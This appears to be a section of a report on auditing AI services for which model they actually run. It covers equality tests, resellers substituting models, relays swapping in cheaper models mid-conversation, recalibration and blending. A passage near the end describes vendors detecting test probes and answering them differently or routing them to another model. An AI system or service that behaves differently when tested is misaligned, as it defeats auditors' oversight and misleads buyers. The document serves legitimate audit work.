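A service that forwards its customers' questions to another company's model, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, may add its own instructions, search results and corrections. These layers can make a test miss a common origin, or find one that doesn't exist. Most measurements of these effects come from services that host or resell another company's model, because an auditor can compare the service's output with that of the model it claims to run.

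Claims about which model a service runs are sometimes doubtful. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services appear in 187 research papers. They used LLMmap, which recognises models from their replies, to test 24 of the models sold by three of these resellers. For 11 of the 24, the replies looked more like a different model's than the advertised model's.

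### Testing whether two services give the same answers equally often

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the weights that Meta publishes for Llama. If P is the trusted copy's distribution of replies and Q is the service's, the hypotheses are

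**H₀: P = Q**

**H₁: P ≠ Q**

The test needs a measure of how alike two replies are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same character or token. They compare only replies to the same prompt, and combine the averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (similarity within P's replies) + (similarity within Q's replies) − 2 × (similarity between P's and Q's replies)

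Suppose the trusted copy's replies match one another at 30% of positions, the service's replies match one another at 34%, and the trusted copy's replies match the service's at 28%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. To test whether chance could explain a value this large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sides and recalculates the MMD. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give at least 0.08, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013.

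In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's services failed, and all of Together AI's passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

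The test checks whether two models have the same output distribution, not whether they share an origin. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. That result is correct, but an auditor who took it as evidence of separate origins would miss that one model was derived from the other. The size of the difference can also mislead. Outputs from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Yet Perplexity's replies to a given prompt varied unusually little, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the weights.

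A pass is more informative than a failure. In the simulations, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family. If two vendors' products pass when compared with each other, they probably run the same model or close relatives. But a pass doesn't prove that a service runs the model it claims to run. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on services whose true models they knew, and it wrongly rejected 4.67% of those running the claimed model and accepted 18.67% of those running a substitute.

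### One added space can change the verdict

Hidden instructions make failures even harder to interpret. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a system message, the text a provider places before the user's question. The message was a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, but Gao and colleagues' test rejected equality in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five where the message was only a space.

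Such changes are common. Wang and colleagues checked the token counts of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and found that 44% deviated from the model's official template.

Their alternative test ignores wording and records which tool a model chooses. For example, a model might be asked to schedule a meeting and given several calendar tools that would work equally well. With 20 such tasks, each repeated 50 times, the test raised one false alarm in the same 15 comparisons and distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 different open models.

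Tool choices also give some evidence of ancestry. Three models in the collection were made by applying the same fine-tuning recipe, Hermes, to different base models. Each model's tool choices were more similar to those of its own base model than to those of the other Hermes models. The purchasing manager can't use this test on a product that returns only a probability. Still, the result supports *Stemma*'s approach of comparing choices instead of wording, an approach that also still worked under mild changes to the prompt and retrieval.

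### A model can pick up another model's style

Earlier messages in a conversation can also change a fingerprint. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied a relay, a service that passes a customer's messages to a model. This relay uses the model the customer pays for in the first four turns and a cheaper one after that, which would cut costs by 52–61% in eight-turn conversations.

A classifier trained to recognise models by their text detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, detection fell to 72%. For Anthropic's smaller Haiku model, it fell from 87% to 54%. When the first model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek's detection rate fell only from 98% to 92%.

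The substitute models seem to have copied the style of the earlier turns. Paraphrasing those turns removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's. Training the classifier on conversations in which one model replaced another helped with DeepSeek, but not with a model absent from the training data.

Long conversations also caused false alarms about honest services. Tian used a common type of probe, asking models for random numbers, and compared their answers late in a conversation with their answers in new ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B usually chose 3 as its random digit in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. The probes wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them. Gao and colleagues' test rejected each of nine honest models at least 55% of the time when its reference replies came from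 new conversations.

Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, compares replies to the same history:

1. The auditor takes one of the relay's replies and the conversation that led to it.
2. She sends that conversation four times to the official service of the model the relay claims to use.
3. A classifier scores all five replies by how typical they are of that model.
4. She records the rank of the relay's reply and repeats the process on later turns.

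If the relay is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. The probability that it comes last is 1/5 on a given turn and (1/5)⁴, or 0.0016, on four turns in a row. LINEUP combines the ranks by Fisher's method, so the relay's replies needn't all come last to count as evidence against it.

With four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of 240 conversations with a substituted model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 without one. Detection ranged from 57% to 97% depending on the pair of models. The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 conversations without a substitute, although the models' reasoning settings also differed from those in the main experiment.

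LINEUP requires an official version of the model that the relay claims to use, and the purchasing manager's vendors haven't named their models. She can still follow the same principle by giving every system the same context and starting a new session for each question.

### When one system recalibrates another's probabilities

Suppose vendor B buys forecasts from vendor A, decides they tend to be too high, and squares each probability before selling it. Squaring is an increasing recalibration, so a higher forecast from A always becomes a higher forecast from B. Vendor C's system is unrelated to both.

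| Case | A | B | C | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% | 41% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 45% | 20% | 33% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 36% | 70% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 68% | 46% | 58% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 85% | 72% | 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a customer acts on every forecast above 50%, A and C lead to the same decision in all five cases, while A and B do so in only three. A's probabilities differ from B's by an average of 21 points and from C's by 10. By both measures, C, the unrelated system, looks closer to A than B does.

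The ranks reverse that result. A and B rank the cases identically, so their rank correlation is 1. A and C differ by one place in four cases, so the squared differences add up to 4:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / [5 × (5² − 1)] = 0.8

Five cases are too few to prove anything, but with several hundred, a correlation near 1 would stand out if the control systems reached only 0.8.

Recalibration also moves switch points. B crosses 50% only where A reaches 70.7%, because 0.707² is 0.5. If A's probability rises by 5 points for each point of polling lead, B switches at a lead about four points larger than A does. The auditor can avoid this problem by looking for ties. If A gives 50% to two quite different elections, B must also give them equal probabilities, whatever increasing recalibration it uses.

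If the vendors return only decisions, she can check whether the disagreements are all in one direction. B is stricter than A, so if the two share an origin, B should never return yes where A returns no. Unrelated systems will usually disagree in both directions. Her control systems should return yes about as often as B does, because any very strict system will rarely return yes where A returns no.

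Some recalibrations change the order in which a system's probabilities rank the cases. For example, a vendor might correct political and economic forecasts with different formulas, in which case the auditor should rank the cases within each topic. Rounding also creates ties, and random variation between repeated answers can reverse the order of cases with similar probabilities.

### Blends, fixed rules and refusals

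Blending is harder to undo. Suppose B averages A's forecast with that of an unrelated model M. B then no longer ranks the cases as A does, but a buyer who averages A and B still gives A's model three-quarters of the weight.

Suppose that, among the questions that resolved Yes, public evidence makes any two unrelated models' forecasts correlate at 0.80, and that every model's forecasts have the same spread. The table shows how strongly a blend then correlates with A.

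| Composition of B | Correlation with A | Same blend with an unrelated model in A's place |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half M | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| One-quarter A, three-quarters M | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Even blends that exclude A correlate with A at more than 0.80, because averaging cancels part of each model's separate error. An auditor who compared a blend with single control models would therefore overestimate the evidence of a common origin. If she used blended controls instead, the difference would be small when A makes up a quarter of the blend.

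A vendor can also split requests between models. When Wang and colleagues sent half the requests to GPT-4o and half to GPT-4o-mini, their tool-choice test no longer distinguished the mixture from GPT-4o. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests that a relay diverts, which is more useful than a yes-or-no result when a service mixes models.

A fixed rule hides evidence of a common origin only in the cases it affects. If a lender refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year, no income will get those applicants approved, so they have no switch point. If this happens in 60 of 200 test profiles, the auditor should report those 60 separately and compare the remaining 140. If B instead requires a minimum income of $50,000, many of its switch points will fall at exactly $50,000, and the higher ones will still match A's.

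Refused probes need the same treatment, but a vendor may refuse only the questions that look like tests, or send only those to a different model. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common probes and mistook 1% of real users' requests for probes. Hiding a probe inside a natural request lowered the recognition rate to 46%. The classifier flagged none of the 320 ordinary conversation turns that Tian used to test LINEUP, so the purchasing manager would do well to use realistic questions about suppliers.

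### Unrelated models with the same source of information

Layers can also make systems more similar. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, for example, one fabricated article shifted the forecasts of models from five providers. Two vendors who use the same search service will repeatedly give their models the same misleading articles and leave out the same useful ones.

Suppose two vendors' forecasting systems retrieve articles from the same service. The articles add a shared error with a standard deviation of 10 points to both forecasts, and each model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two systems' errors then correlate at 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8, although the models are unrelated. A shared feed of credit scores or shipping data would have the same effect. Comparing the pair with control systems that use other sources wouldn't reveal that the shared source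 caused the correlation, because the controls' errors would be much less alike.

The cause of a similarity can be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of medical questions. All three answered about 37% correctly, while Google's own service answered 83.82% correctly. The resellers' answers were consistent with Google's in 49.57% to 49.65% of cases. The resellers may have had the same supplier or the same software fault, since 11 of the 17 resellers in the wider survey used one open-source program or its derivatives, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause from the scores.

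Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* explains why this problem is general. Different companies may control the model, the search step, the filters and the formatting, and each usually sees only its own part. Testing the finished product shows how it behaves, but not which part causes that behavior.

### Changing one layer at a time

An auditor can separate the effects of the layers if the vendors cooperate. She first prepares a file of dated documents for each question and turns off live search, so that every system reads the same evidence in the same order. She then switches off one layer at a time and repeats the comparison, giving control systems the same evidence.

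In this invented example, B blends A's model with another, recalibrates the result and applies fixed rules. C and D run unrelated models but use the same search service. The figures are rank correlations across 300 questions. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Setting | A and B | C and D | Other unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products as sold | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Same frozen evidence, no search | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.88 |
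| B's fixed rules off | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.88 |
| B's second model off | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.88 |
| B's recalibration off | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.88 |

Tests of the products as sold would have wrongly found that A and B were independent and that C and D were related. Freezing the evidence makes most unrelated pairs more alike, so the auditor has to measure the controls again. It also removes the apparent link between C and D. A and B stand out once the rules are turned off, and removing the second model makes their relationship unmistakable. Turning off the recalibration would not change the ranks, but it would bring the probabilities closer together.

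The order of the changes can matter because layers affect one another. For example, a rule that applies only to forecasts above 90% will affect more cases after a recalibration that raises the forecasts. B has three layers to switch on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, few enough to test them all.

The systems must also stay the same during the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour changed even though the requested model name did not, and that the cause could not be determined. The auditor should therefore query all the systems at about the same time and repeat some early questions at the end.

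If a vendor won't turn off its system's search, a tester can write questions about an invented supplier and include all the evidence in each question. A search is then unlikely to find anything relevant. This doesn't disable the other layers, and the system may behave differently with invented companies than with real ones.

### What a vendor must disclose before a negative result means much

A test that finds no link between two products is weak evidence of independence if the auditor doesn't know what surrounds their models. She needs answers to at least these questions:

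| Question for the vendor | What could otherwise explain a negative result |
|---|---|
| Which models contribute to an answer, and in what shares? | A blend, or a router that sends test questions elsewhere |
| Do you buy access from the developer or from a reseller? | A reseller that substitutes another model |
| Which search services and data feeds do you use? | Different evidence given to the same model |
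| How do you turn the model's output into the final answer? | Recalibration or a different decision threshold |
| Which rules can override the model, and how often do they? | Decisions that don't come from the model |
| Which requests do you refuse, filter or answer from stored replies? | Probes that never reached the model |
| When did you last change any of these? | Two versions tested as if they were one |

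Zhang and colleagues' criteria for separating documented from undocumented resellers suggest follow-up questions, such as whose account pays for the model and which legal entity runs the service. A signed build record can fill in part of the table, but only for the layers the vendor chose to list.

Access to a system is better evidence than the vendor's answers to questions about it. The most useful access is to the model's raw output for each test question, recorded before the vendor recalibrates it, blends it with other outputs or applies rules. A vendor that considers its layers a trade secret could give this output to a trusted third party instead of the testers.

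The auditor should also measure whether her test can detect models she knows are related when one runs behind the same proprietary layers. For instance, vendor B could temporarily run a fine-tuned copy of an open model inside its product, and she could test the product against the original. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A and B share a model, and her test has a 1% false positive rate. If the test detects 90% of known relatives behind B's layers, a negative result lowers that probability to about 2.5%. If the layers reduce detection to 20%, the same result lowers it only to about 17%.
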